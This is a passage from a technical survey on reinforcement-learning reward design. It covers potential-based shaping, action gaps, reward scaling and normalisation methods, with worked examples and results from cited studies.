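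This seems to conflict with the success of shaping in practice, but an example in an appendix to the paper resolves the conflict. An agent descends a binary tree with H levels, and only one leaf has a reward. A shaped version of this reward gives 1 for the correct first choice and −1 for the first wrong choice after it, so always taking the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal. If the agent's estimates start at 0, it soon finds the correct first choice, then learns to avoid each later wrong turn by trying it and receiving −1. The number of episodes it needs is proportional to H/ε. If the estimates start at −1, a wrong turn the agent has tried looks no worse than a right one it hasn't, and the search takes at least about 2ᴴ⁻² episodes. The search also takes exponential time with the original goal reward and estimates that start at 0.

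Dann and colleagues conclude that shaping helps here through optimistic or pessimistic starting values and doesn't change ε-greedy exploration itself, which agrees with Wiewiora's theorem. Dann and colleagues' bound on the number of episodes must hold for any starting values, so it can't reflect the benefit of good ones.

The exact invariance holds for tabular value functions. For other approximators, Dann and colleagues define the gap in terms of the errors that the available value functions can make. Their bound assumes that the approximator can represent the optimal Q-function and every bootstrapped target, and that each fit finds the best solution. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for deep networks.

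### Using a potential to rule states out

A designer's guess at the values can reduce the search directly if the algorithm treats it as an upper limit on each state's value. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) analyses such an algorithm. The designer supplies a guess Ṽ and a factor β such that V is at most βṼ in every state. The algorithm builds on UCBVI, a standard method that adds a bonus to actions the agent has seldom tried. The algorithm uses the guess to set the size of this bonus and to cap estimated values at βṼ, but not to change the reward.

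With that ceiling, the agent can dismiss an action as soon as the most it could lead to is less than the state is already worth, and it never needs to visit states reachable only through dismissed actions. The same test in the discounted corridor shows roughly how accurate the ceiling must be. At distance 2, stepping away is worth 0.729 and the square is worth 0.9, so a ceiling less than 23% too high rules the step out. At the wall, the values are 0.656 and 0.729, so the ceiling must be less than 11% too high. A larger action gap therefore lets the agent use a less accurate ceiling.

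The main theorem limits the total return that the agent loses over T episodes. The leading term grows in proportion to

H × (highest ceiling) × √(remaining states × actions × T)

where H is the length of an episode, and where the remaining states are those that the guess has failed to rule out. A second term covers the cost of ruling out the others and grows only with the logarithm of T. If half the states drop out, the agent needs about half as many episodes to bring its average loss down to a given level, as far as the leading term goes. The comparable bound for the standard method has H in place of the highest ceiling, because without a guess the agent must allow for a reward of 1 at every step. For a task with 100 steps in which no ceiling is above 1.5, a factor of 100 becomes 1.5.

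In simulated mazes, Gupta and colleagues made their guesses by multiplying the true values by random factors. The gains were large when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal on one side, because the guess ruled out searching the other half. They were much smaller in a single corridor leading to the goal, where there was little to rule out. Moderate errors in the guess did little harm, but very large ones slowed learning.

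This result is compatible with Dann and colleagues' invariance result, which concerns an agent that receives the potential as reward and explores at random. Gupta and colleagues' agent counts what it has tried and is given a ceiling known to be valid. They prove that rough estimates of state values can shorten exploration, which is a weaker claim than that shaping rewards do so in any algorithm. Agents that use deep networks rarely meet these conditions. In a large problem, the agent may never see the same state twice, which makes simple counts useless, and a ceiling that is too low in one state on the best path can keep the agent from reaching the goal.

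### Simple tasks with complicated value functions

An agent that has explored everything still has to represent the values. For example, suppose a state x between 0 and 1 doubles at each step and drops any whole part, so that 0.3 is followed by 0.6 and then 0.2. At each step, the agent can press a button for a reward of 0.1 or leave it alone, and its choice doesn't affect x. It also receives a reward of 1 on every step that begins with x at 0.5 or above. The rule for the next state can be written in one line, and the optimal policy is always to press.

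The value function is far more complicated than either. Whether the agent receives the 1 at each step depends on the next binary digit of the starting state, so with T steps left the value jumps between 2ᵀ flat pieces, more than a million for 20 steps. A network with a single hidden layer of rectified linear units can bend its output only once per unit, so it would need over a million units to follow every jump. A deeper network could reproduce the doubling layer by layer with far fewer units, but training would have to find that solution.

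If the designer removes the reward of 1, pressing is still optimal, but the value no longer depends on x, so a single number can represent it instead of an enormous shallow network. The two reward functions differ only by potential-based shaping, since the agent can't influence the reward that was removed.

Switching to an equivalent reward helps less when the optimal policy is complicated. Dong, Luo and colleagues proved in 2020 that some tasks with a one-dimensional state and very simple dynamics have optimal Q-functions and optimal policies whose number of pieces must grow exponentially with the horizon. Shaping with the optimal values would make V zero everywhere in such a task, but the best action would still depend on fine details of the state, which a network would have to represent to choose correctly. Results of this kind give a lower limit on the error of a network of a given size,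 based on what it can represent. They don't establish whether training gets close to that limit.

### When shaping reduces the error from missing features

A theorem from November 2026 gives an exact condition for shaping to reduce the error of one type of approximation. Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SUAF*, describe a way of learning features of an environment before anyone has chosen a reward. The features, called Spectral Universal Advantage Features, capture how the current action affects what happens later under a fixed policy π. Given a reward, the method splits the advantage of each action into an immediate part and a delayed part:

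A(s, a) = [r(s, a) − average of r over π's actions in s] + γ/(1 − γ) × Σ σᵢ fᵢ(s, a) bᵢ

The method calculates the immediate part exactly. In the sum, each fᵢ is a feature of the current state and action, σᵢ measures how strongly that feature predicts a pattern of future events, and bᵢ is the reward's component along that pattern. If the designer keeps only the k strongest features, the squared error is [γ/(1 − γ)]² times the sum of σᵢ²bᵢ² over the features left out. A reward that depends mainly on weak, long-range effects of actions is therefore hard to approximate.

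Under shaping with a potential Φ, the squared error becomes

γ² ‖(I − Πₖ) C T (V − Φ)‖²

where V is the value function of π. The expression is easiest to read from right to left. T averages V − Φ over the next states that each action can lead to. C subtracts the policy's average over actions, which leaves only what the choice of action affects. I − Πₖ removes whatever the k features can represent, and the norm weights the remainder by how often the policy visits each state and action.

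If Φ equals V, the error is zero for any k, including k = 0. The average shaped reward for an action is then r + γE[V(s′)] − V(s), which equals the advantage, Q − V. The immediate part therefore contains the whole advantage, so there is nothing left for the features to approximate.

The corridor gives an example with no features. Let π be the coin toss, whose values are 0.71, 0.47, 0.34 and 0.27. At distance 2, stepping towards the goal has a true advantage of 0.9 × (0.712 − 0.336)/2, or 0.169. Neither step from there earns an immediate reward, so the method estimates the advantage as 0. With the rough potential of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, a step towards the goal earns 0 and a step away earns −0.18. The estimate becomes 0.09, and the error falls from 0.169 to 0.079. This potential is a poor estimate of the coin-toss values, too high by 0.29 to 0.46 in every square. But most of that excess is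 common to all four squares, and the common part cancels when the agent compares its two actions at distance 2. As Tang and colleagues point out, ordinary prediction error is therefore the wrong way to judge a potential for this purpose.

Shaping can also increase the error. It avoids doing so if and only if 2⟨b, z⟩ + ‖z‖² ≤ 0, where b lists the discarded contributions of the original reward and z lists what shaping adds to them. With a single discarded feature and b = 1, this means z must lie between −2 and 0. The potential has to cancel some of the discarded contribution without overshooting by more than the original error.

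The theorem is about how well the approximator fits the value function, given the policy, the exact features and the expected next potentials. A deep critic has to learn from samples while its policy changes, and it has no separate component that calculates the immediate part exactly. An ordinary network that outputs Q-values must represent the action gaps, whatever their source, and shaping does not change these gaps.

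Tang and colleagues tested the idea on Taxi, a small problem in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. The delivery reward is nonzero for only 4 of the 2,400 state-action pairs. The 64 strongest features captured less than 1% of the delayed signal, and an agent that improved its policy once, using exact features, needed all 399 to become optimal. The researchers then used a full model of the environment to calculate potentials that moved the part of the signal beyond the 4, 16 or 64 strongest features into the immediate reward. With exact features, the agent now found the optimal policy with only 4, 16 or 64 features, respectively. With features learned from data, it achieved 40% to 47% of the possible improvement, compared with about zero under the original reward.

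## Experiments in small worlds where the right answer is known

In a small environment, researchers can exactly compute the optimal policy for any reward. They can therefore confirm that a reward is correct before training starts, so if learning is slow, the cause must be something else.

### Five thousand correct rewards for one grid

Sowerby and colleagues used a small textbook grid with a goal square and a lava square. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. They fixed a target policy, then drew about 10 million reward functions at random, each giving every state a reward between −1 and 1. The target policy was optimal under 5,000 of them, or about one in 2,000.

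They ran Q-learning for 10,000 steps on each correct reward and counted the steps at which the agent's preferred action matched the target policy. The totals varied widely, although every reward would eventually have led to the same policy.

The spread has to come from how the agent explores and how quickly information about rewards travels between states. The agent kept its estimates in a table, so there was no approximator that could fit some value functions better than others.

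To predict which rewards would lead to fast learning, Sowerby and colleagues defined a reward's "subjective discount" as the smallest discount factor for which the target policy is optimal at every value from there up to the environment's own discount factor. A low value means even a short-sighted agent would choose correctly. The subjective discount describes only the reward, and the agent still trains with the environment's discount factor. Among the random rewards, a low subjective discount correlated with fast learning, though imperfectly.

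### Designing a reward by linear programming

The random search found subjective discounts down to about 0.55. Sowerby and colleagues then designed rewards directly with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. It applies here because the values of a fixed policy are linear in the rewards.

In the four-square corridor, suppose entering the goal gives a reward g and every other step gives s. An agent that walks to the goal from distance 3 gets a value of 0.81g + 1.9s. If it first steps away, the value is 0.656g + 3.439s. The difference, called the action gap, is 0.154(g − 10s), and at the wall it is 0.073(g − 10s). The linear program finds the rewards between −1 and 1 that make the smallest gap as large as possible, both at the environment's discount factor and at a chosen lower one. In the corridor, the answer is g = 1 and s = −1.

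For the textbook grid, the program chose a step cost of 0.0223, a goal reward of 0.6119 and a lava penalty of 1. The original rewards looked similar, with a step cost of 0.04, a goal reward of 1 and the same lava penalty. After 100,000 steps, the agent had preferred the correct action 88,364 times under the new rewards and 83,666 times under the original ones, averaged over 100 runs. It therefore made 29% fewer mistakes under the new rewards.

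The program could lower the subjective discount almost to zero on this grid, but the agent learned fastest at an intermediate value. Sowerby and colleagues suggest that planning over a moderately short horizon may act as regularisation. They also required every gap to be at least 0.01, because the program might otherwise shrink the gap almost to nothing to get a lower subjective discount.

### A chain in which the action gap is misleading

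The same researchers compared three rewards on a chain of 60 states, with the agent starting at one end, the goal at the other and a discount factor of 0.95. The first gave 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The second was the step penalty that Koenig and Simmons had analysed, which gave −1 at every state before the goal and 0 at the goal. The third, called "combo", came from the linear program and gave 1 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. The agent learned much faster with the step penalty and the combo than with the goal-only reward.

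Their smallest action gaps were 0.0485 for the penalty, 0.0509 for the combo and 0.0024 for the goal reward. These gaps differ only because of scale, which weakens their apparent support for the idea that large gaps help. The gap is again a multiple of one expression, here 0.00242(g − 20s), where 20 is 1/(1 − 0.95), so the penalty's gap is exactly 20 times that of the goal reward. Multiplying the goal reward by 20 and shaping it with a potential of 20 in every state turns it into the penalty. Multiplying it by 21 instead, with the same potential, gives the combo.

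Scaling the reward can't help this agent if its estimates start at 0 and it explores by ε-greedy, because multiplying every reward by 20 also multiplies every estimate by 20 and leaves its choices unchanged. The potential helps because, by Wiewiora's theorem, it is equivalent to a higher starting estimate. The table adds a fourth reward, the goal reward times 20, to separate the effect of scale from that of the potential. The last column lists, for each reward, an equivalent agent that trains on the plain goal reward from a different starting estimate.

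| Reward | Smallest action gap | Subjective discount, with gaps of at least 0.01 | Equivalent starting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | 0.0024 | none | 0 |
| Goal reward × 20 | 0.0485 | 0.917 | 0 |
| Step penalty | 0.0485 | 0.925 | 1 |
| Combo | 0.0509 | 0.924 | 0.95 |

The scaled goal reward has the same action gap as the penalty and the lowest subjective discount of the four rewards, yet an agent would learn from it exactly as slowly as from the original goal reward. The two fast rewards correspond to optimistic starting estimates. Neither the action gap nor the subjective discount explains the result on this chain, although both may still help to compare rewards that differ by more than scaling and shaping.

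### Subgoals and dense rewards

Sowerby and colleagues next placed 19 subgoals along the chain, one at every third state. One reward gave −0.7 at each subgoal, 1 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. The agent learned more slowly from this reward than from the combo reward, which has no subgoals.

This reward is only just correct, and a designer who checked only for correctness would have accepted it even though it was almost hackable. An agent at the first subgoal can step off it and back on, collecting −0.7 on every other step, whereas on the way to the goal it collects −0.7 on every third step. At a discount factor of 0.95, one detour lowers the agent's return by only about 0.004. At 0.949, the detour raises the return, and the best policy near the start is to step on and off the first subgoal forever.

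The linear program instead chose subgoal rewards that rose towards the goal. This lowered the subjective discount from 0.951 to 0.823, and the agent learned significantly faster. When every state could have its own reward, the program found a jagged pattern with a subjective discount of 0.213. All of its intermediate rewards were negative, so none could draw the agent away from the goal. A second dense reward, which the researchers picked for an action gap near 0, did much worse. A correct reward at every state therefore does not guarantee fast learning.

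These designed rewards differ from the goal reward by more than scaling and shaping, so they may rank flawed policies differently. The program that chooses them also needs the target policy and a model of the environment, and a designer who had both could control the agent directly. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022), which shares three authors with the earlier study, calls the approach impractical for this reason.

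Their alternative sorts states into tiers from worst to best and gives each tier a fixed reward, with rewards rising steeply from one tier to the next. The designer needs to know which states are better but not how actions lead from one to another. The guarantee is weaker than correctness for a chosen policy, because it rules out only policies that another policy beats by both reaching good states sooner and reaching bad states later.

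One of their comparisons uses two equivalent rewards for an agent on a grid that must pick up four flags in order and then reach the goal. The first reward is a penalty of 1 per step, with a bonus of 1 at the goal. The second adds potential-based shaping, with a negative potential that rises towards 0 as the agent collects flags. Although the shaping reflects the agent's progress, Q-learning with initial estimates of 0 did orders of magnitude worse with it than without it.

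The shaped reward for staying in a tier explains why. If a tier's potential were −100 and the discount factor 0.9, a step within the tier would earn 0.9 × (−100) + 100 − 1 = 9. In general, according to Müller and Kudenko, the first update raises an estimate if the shaped reward is more than (1 − γ) times the starting estimate. A reward of 9 would therefore raise an estimate that started at 0, and the agent would repeat the action it had just tried. Zhou and colleagues also started every estimate at 100,000, where a reward has to exceed 10,000 to raise an estimate. The agent then avoided actions it had already tried under the shaped reward too.

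Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential when the initial estimates are awkward to change, as with a neural network. The constant offsets the usual reward and the initial estimate, so that the sign of the shaping reward shows whether a step was an improvement. It can't do this for the step that ends an episode, because terminal states must keep a potential of 0. With a penalty of 1 per step, γ at 0.9 and initial estimates of 0, the constant would add 10 to the reward for ending the episode anywhere, including in a trap.

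### Fitting a network to exact values

All of the results so far reflect both the difficulty of finding rewards and the difficulty of learning values. In *In Reinforcement Learning, All Objective Functions Are Not Equal*, Laroche and van Seijen (2018) removed exploration and bootstrapping by calculating exact values and training a network to reproduce them with supervised learning.

The task was to collect five randomly placed fruits on a 5-by-5 grid as quickly as possible. It had 1,386,375 states, but each was easy to solve by trying every order of collection. The researchers trained the network, which had two hidden layers of 100 and 50 units, for 500 passes over 1,000 random states. They then had an agent move to whichever neighbouring square the network gave the highest value, and measured how long it took to collect all the fruit.

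They tried four targets for the network. The table shows each target for a state with one fruit one step to the left and another two steps to the right, with γ = 0.8.

| Target | What the network has to predict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tour length | Minus the fewest steps that collect all the fruit | −4 |
| Discounted return | The return for collecting the fruit in the best order | 0.8 + 0.8⁴ = 1.21 |
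| Summed parts | The value of each fruit as if it were the only one, added together | 0.8 + 0.8² = 1.44 |
| Separate parts | The same values, with one output for each location | 0.8 and 0.64 |

Tour length was the hardest target to learn, followed by the discounted return. Treating each fruit separately made training easier by about a factor of 10, and giving each location its own output helped further. The network was large enough for all four targets. With unlimited samples, the agents trained on tour length and discounted return did much better than even a perfect version of the summed target would allow. The order of difficulty was therefore due to how much the network could learn from 1,000 examples. The corridor's critics were an example of the same fit between value function and approximator.

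The easier targets are not fully optimal because they ignore the order in which the fruits are collected. Suppose the agent stands in the centre of the grid with four fruits around it, each two steps away in a different direction. With γ at 0.9, the summed target gives the centre a value of 4 × 0.9² = 3.24. After one step to the right, the agent can eat the fruit there, which leaves the other three at distance 4 and scores 1 + 3 × 0.9⁴ = 2.97, or it can return to the centre for 3.24. It therefore goes back each time and never eats any fruit. Laroche and van Seijen report that such "attractors" make the summed and separate targets perform much worse as γ approaches 1.

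The discount factor γ mattered for the discounted return as well. Performance was best at about 0.7 or 0.8 and worse on either side, including above 0.9, where practitioners usually set it. With a single fruit and γ at 0.3, moving from distance 2 to distance 1 raises the value about 1,370 times as much as moving from distance 8 to distance 7, so a network has to be extremely precise far from the fruit. With γ at 0.8 the ratio is 3.8. With γ at 0.99 it is close to 1, but every difference is small, and a wasted step reduces the value by only about 1%.

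These results, which Laroche and van Seijen call preliminary, come from one task and one small network. In *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022) also trained on exact values, in a different setting, and found that training time can limit how well a network fits them. Their state is a number between 0 and 1, and each of two actions moves it according to a random zigzag function. The optimal values form a jagged curve. A four-layer network with 400 units per layer fitted this curve poorly after 400 passes over the data. A network three times as deep still fitted it poorly, but the original network fitted it well after 2,000 passes.

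The usual explanation is that neural networks learn smooth trends long before fine detail. In this family of tasks, the value functions had more fine detail at higher discount factors and over longer horizons. When Yang and colleagues first passed the state through a layer of sine waves, the network needed only 400 passes. The reward stayed the same throughout, so these results show how much learning depends on the learner, but not which reward would have been easier to learn.

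### The same reward in ten parts

In the 2017 study that introduced consistent training targets, van Seijen and colleagues tested whether splitting a reward helps when the agent has to bootstrap. Five fruits appeared among ten possible locations on a 10-by-10 grid, and the agent received a reward of 1 for each fruit. Both methods in the comparison used the same network, which had a group of outputs for each location and a fixed final layer that added the ten groups up. The standard method, DQN (a deep Q-network, or Q-learning with a neural network), trained the sum on the total reward. The hybrid method trained each group on the reward from its own location.

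Both methods learned from experience collected by a random policy, so they did not differ in exploration. The hybrid agent clearly did better than DQN. It learned best when its targets were the values of a random policy, while DQN learned best with optimal values.

A random policy's values for the ten separate rewards add up exactly to its values for the total reward, so DQN and the hybrid method can be trained toward the same function with the same network and the same kind of data. DQN did worse with this target than with optimal values, and worse than the hybrid method did with either target. The hybrid method's advantage on this target therefore comes from the training signal, which identifies the location that each reward belongs to, and not from a simpler final function. Separate outputs helped in the 2018 experiment for the same reason.

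Splitting also let the researchers use what they knew about the task. When each group received only the agent's position and the presence of its own fruit, the hybrid agent improved, whereas DQN got worse with the same restricted network. Telling the hybrid agent which states were terminal improved it much further, because each group could then use an exact table. None of these changes altered the total reward, so a designer can sometimes make learning easier just by giving an agent more information about the reward.

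### Uneven action gaps

In 2019, van Seijen and colleagues varied the discount factor in a chain of 50 states where the optimal policy stayed the same. Critics with wide features failed at low discount factors, but tabular critics did not. They then tested three explanations for this.

The first hypothesis was that low discount factors make the action gaps too small. The researchers multiplied every reward by 100, which made every gap 100 times larger, but performance hardly changed. The second was that the gaps are too small relative to the action values. To test this, they added rewards that raised every action value by 100, which made the relative gaps much smaller, but performance again hardly changed.

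Their remaining explanation was that the gaps differ too much in size from state to state. In a chain with a single reward at one end, the gap shrinks by a factor of γ with every step away from it. Over 40 states it falls to about 1.5% of its original size when γ is 0.9, and to less than a trillionth when γ is 0.5. Training on average squared error tends to make errors similar in size everywhere, so an error that is harmless near the reward can be larger than the gap far away. Van Seijen and colleagues offer this mechanism as a possibility that needs more experiments.

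To test whether unevenness was the cause, they trained the critic on the logarithm of the values rather than the values themselves. The logarithm of γᵈ is d times the logarithm of γ, so each step of distance now changes the target by the same amount. A small constant inside the logarithm keeps it finite but limits the distance at which the critic can detect a reward. The method needs extra steps to handle random outcomes and negative rewards, but they proved that it converges to the same optimal values as ordinary Q-learning when the values are stored in a table. With the same features as before, it also solved the chain at low discount factors.

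They also added the method to DQN and tested it on 55 Atari games. They tuned the discount factor on six of the games and found that 0.96 worked best, compared with 0.99 for ordinary DQN. The method performed strongly, but they doubt that the lower discount factor alone explains this, and much lower values such as 0.5 did not help.

Scaling and potential-based shaping can't even out the gaps, so doing that through the reward requires the wider set of equivalent rewards. The linear program of Sowerby and colleagues works in this set and raises the smallest gap while keeping all rewards between −1 and 1, which should tend to make the gaps more even. They tested its rewards only with tabular learners, for which uneven gaps do little harm.

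### Equivalent rewards with an approximate critic

The most direct test of whether some equivalent rewards are easier to approximate than others would be to train one network, on the same states, to reproduce the exact value function of each. Sowerby and colleagues kept the optimal policy fixed but used tables instead of networks. The fruit experiments used networks, but their easiest targets were not fully optimal. Several other studies come closer to this test, but each leaves out part of it.

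The 2019 study's tests of its two failed explanations are comparisons of this kind. The critic used shared features, and regular sweeps over all states removed exploration. Scaling the rewards and raising all the values both preserve the optimal policy, and neither made much difference. But these are the simplest such changes, and the features were fixed in advance instead of learned. The Taxi experiment with spectral features found a large benefit from shaping without any exploration, but its method computed immediate rewards exactly, which an ordinary critic does not do.

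In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of adding a constant to every reward in tasks that never end, where doing so doesn't change the ranking of policies. In one task, an agent accepts or rejects jobs of different priority for a limited number of servers. They added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward, and tabular Q-learning behaved very differently in the five versions. When the agent subtracted a running estimate of the average reward, it learned about equally well in all of them. The same pattern appeared with linear features and with a neural network in a game of catching falling fruit.

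Their explanation is the size of the values. An average reward of r adds r/(1 − γ) to the value of every state, but this offset doesn't change which action is best. In the server task with γ = 0.999, the largest action values in recently visited states averaged about 1,434 without centring and 0.51 with it. A critic that must first learn a large common offset can easily miss the small differences between actions.

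Adding a constant to the rewards also changes how optimistic the initial estimates are, so the control experiments mix its effect on exploration with its effect on value estimation. Naik and colleagues isolated value estimation in a row of seven states, where the agent chose its actions by a fixed coin-toss policy and only had to estimate their values. The offset was 2.5 with γ at 0.9 and 25 with γ at 0.99. Centring reduced the error much faster in both cases, though the final error was slightly higher because the estimate of the average kept changing. The test shows that learning an offset takes time, but because the critic was a table, it doesn't show that a network approximates the centred values better.

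Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, compared the goal reward and the step penalty by training DQN on Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They extended the valley to make the goal harder to find. The goal reward was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the step penalty was −1 per step and 0 at the goal. At any fixed discount factor below 1, scaling and shaping with a constant potential turn one reward into the other, as on the 60-state chain.

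The researchers sometimes returned the car to its starting point during training, which cut short long, fruitless searches. Under the goal reward, a moderate rate of resets led the car to the goal more often and sped up learning. Under the step penalty, resets made little difference, and the highest rates were slightly harmful. In the standard, shallower valley, where the car finds the goal reliably, resets didn't help under either reward.

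The two rewards therefore produced different results in the extended valley at least partly because of exploration. Theory had not settled whether a step penalty would still push an agent towards unfamiliar states when a network shares each update among many states. In this task, the penalty did make the goal easier to find with a network. The experiment measured steps to the goal and how often the car reached it, so it does not show whether the network also approximated one value function more accurately than the other.

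## Experiments with deep networks: reward scale, density and delay

In Atari games or robot control, nobody can compute the optimal policy, so researchers have to judge a reward by learning curves and final scores. They can still learn something by comparing equivalent rewards, which make the same behaviour optimal. If the same network does well with one and badly with the other, the cause must lie in how the network learns.

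### Why the scale of a reward matters at all

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c changes neither the optimal policy nor the size of the action gaps relative to the values. If a linear critic starts with every weight at 0 and learns by plain gradient descent, the only effect on training is that each weight is c times as large at every step.

Deep networks behave differently because some of their settings have a fixed size. A minimal example is a network whose output is the product of two weights, both starting at 0.5, trained by gradient descent on half the squared error with a step size of 0.01. With a target of 1, the output rises from 0.25 to within 1% of the target after about 280 updates. Dividing the rewards by 1,000 lowers the target to 0.001, and the output is still more than twice that after 34,000 updates. Learning slows because the gradient for each weight is the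 error times the other weight, and both factors shrink with the output. If the rewards are multiplied by 1,000, the output jumps to 1.9 million on the third update and then diverges.

A different step size would fix the training run with large rewards but would be wrong for other reward scales. Adam, the most common optimiser, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which prevents most exploding updates. But each weight then moves by roughly the same amount per update regardless of the reward scale, so the network takes longer to reach large values and overshoots small ones.

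The actor's objective can also contain a fixed-size term. Soft actor–critic, a standard method for robot control, trains its actor to maximise Q plus a bonus for random behaviour, weighted by α. The best policy for a given Q then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), so if α is fixed, the reward scale changes the policy that training aims for as well as the speed of training. At distance 1 in the four-square corridor, the two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0.81. With α fixed at 0.1, the best policy steps towards the goal 87% of the time. Dividing the rewards by 10 lowers this to 55%, and multiplying them by 10 raises it to nearly 100%.

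*Effects of sparse rewards of different magnitudes in the speed of learning* (2020) reports that larger penalties raised a simulated robot's success rate up to a point, beyond which they stopped helping or did harm. The robot received −1 until it succeeded and 0 afterwards, so increasing the penalty increased the reward scale.

### Clipping rewards and rescaling targets

When DeepMind researchers trained DQN on Atari games in 2013, they wanted to use the same hyperparameters for games with very different scoring systems, so they clipped every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1. This keeps the value targets in a similar range across games, but it can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent can collect either a single reward of 10 or two rewards of 1 in a row. At a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are 10 and 1.9. After clipping, they are 1 and 1.9, so the two smaller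 rewards become the better option.

Dividing rewards by a common number preserves the ratios between them. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) divided each reward by the largest one so far in the game instead of keeping only its sign. The ratios mattered because the paper studied games with large, late rewards.

PopArt, a method from 2016, rescales the critic's targets instead of the rewards. The network outputs a normalised value n, and the critic's estimate is σn + μ, where μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the targets. Whenever μ or σ changes, PopArt also adjusts the network's last layer to keep the estimates the same. Without this adjustment, each change would corrupt what the critic had already learned. For example, if μ moves from 0 to 20 and σ from 1 to 10, the output for an estimate of 25 must change from 25 to 0.5, and PopArt makes this change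 immediately.

Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested PopArt with A2C, a basic actor–critic method, on Catch, a small game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball. Luo multiplied all rewards by 0.001, 1 or 1,000 and ran 12 training runs for each combination. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means perfect play.

| Reward multiplier | A2C | A2C with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
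| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

An agent that learns to play almost perfectly with the original reward learns nothing when that reward is multiplied or divided by a thousand. PopArt, which normalises the critic's targets, fixes this for the larger reward but doesn't help with the smaller one.

The size of the effect depends on the task. Luo also trained A2C, without PopArt, on Breakout and Freeway from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, with multipliers from 0.01 to 100. In Breakout, A2C kept at least 92% of its usual performance at every multiplier except 0.01, where it kept 77%. In Freeway, it kept less than 1% at 0.01 and 0.1, and 70% at 100. Shrinking the rewards may reduce performance more in Freeway because a successful agent collects rewards there about one-ninth as often as in Breakout, but two games are too few to tell.

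### Scaling inside a modern learner

A system from 2025 called SimbaV2 normalises nearly everything that could vary in size, including the inputs, the weights and the rewards. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built it on soft actor–critic and used the same settings for 57 simulated control tasks. For the rewards, the system keeps a running discounted sum G within each episode and computes

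scaled reward = r / max(σ, G_largest / G_limit)

Here σ is the standard deviation of G so far (with a tiny constant added to its square to avoid dividing by zero), G_largest is the highest G so far, and G_limit is the highest return the critic can represent. Suppose σ is 20, G_largest is 300 and G_limit is 5. The formula then divides rewards by 60, the larger of 20 and 300/5, so a reward of 30 becomes 0.5. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 would raise the divisor to 60,000 and leave the scaled reward at 0.5.

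The critic needs an upper limit because it is categorical, meaning that it outputs probabilities for a fixed list of possible returns. Its estimate is the average of these returns weighted by their probabilities. One of Luo's agents has a similar critic, which represents a target of 0.35 as a probability of 0.65 on the return 0 and 0.35 on the return 1. Training moves each output in proportion to the difference between its predicted and target probabilities. This difference lies between −1 and 1, whereas the gradient of a squared error grows with the error. Large rewards therefore can't cause explosive updates, but the critic can't represent targets outside the list's range.

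Lee and colleagues scale the rewards without subtracting their mean, because shifting every reward by a constant can change the optimal policy in tasks where episodes end, as it does in the corridor.

They also removed parts of the system one at a time. The scores below are average normalised returns. The right-hand column covers MuJoCo, a set of five simulated bodies whose rewards vary widely.

| Version | All 57 tasks | MuJoCo |
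|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.892 | 1.617 |
| No reward scaling | 0.852 | 1.395 |
| Squared error instead of a categorical critic | 0.846 | 1.343 |
| Scaling by σ alone | 0.868 | 1.620 |

The differences in the middle column are about as large as the uncertainty in the averages. Even without reward scaling, SimbaV2 did better than its predecessor, which scored 0.780. Reward scale has a modest effect in a learner with this much other normalisation.

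Scaling by σ alone hurt performance mainly on easy tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Once the agent gets nearly the same high return in every episode, σ becomes small, and dividing by it pushes the targets beyond the critic's range. The formula has a second term to prevent this.

### Small differences between large values

Rescaling the reward doesn't remove the kind of large common offset that Naik and colleagues studied. Suppose an agent in a long corridor receives a reward of −1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.995. When the agent is 100 steps from the goal, stepping towards it has a value of −78.8 and stepping away has a value of −80.1. The difference is about 1/65 of either value, however the designer scales the reward.

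Park, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming*, compared the size of the advantage, Q − V, with the size of Q in ten environments where simulated robots walk through mazes, move cubes or solve puzzles. The agents learned offline, from a fixed dataset. The average size of Q ranged from 102 to 1,065 across the environments, and the average size of the advantage from 0.60 to 14.8. The advantage was between 1/330 and 1/22 of the size of Q, depending on the environment.

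These ratios made it hard to balance the two terms in the actor's training objective. One term favours actions with a high Q, and the other, with weight α, keeps the actor close to the recorded actions. A common way to balance them is to divide Q by its average size, but most of Q is the same for all actions, so this leaves the differences between actions at 1/330 of the intended strength in one environment and 1/22 in another. Park and colleagues instead divided by the average size of the advantage, which gives those differences the same strength in every environment.

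The two methods used the same critic, so the results differ only because of the actor. With one α for all ten environments, the best average success rate was 49.3% when dividing by the advantage, 29.5% when dividing by Q, and 24.5% with no normalisation. Tuning α separately for each environment removed most of the difference. In a related comparison with such tuning, the success rates were 47.6% and 46.3% after a million training steps, although the gap grew to 58.0% against 51.7% after three million. Much of the apparent effect of reward scale therefore came from using one α for tasks that needed different values.

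The actor's update under this normalisation doesn't change if the designer multiplies all rewards by a positive number, or if V and Q both shift by the same amount in a state. Potential-based shaping produces this kind of shift, so it helps this type of actor only if it helps the critic. It can help the critic, which has to learn the full values. When advantages are 1/330 of the size of Q, a 0.3% error in Q for one action but not another is about as large as the advantage.

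### Finding a sparse reward and learning from it

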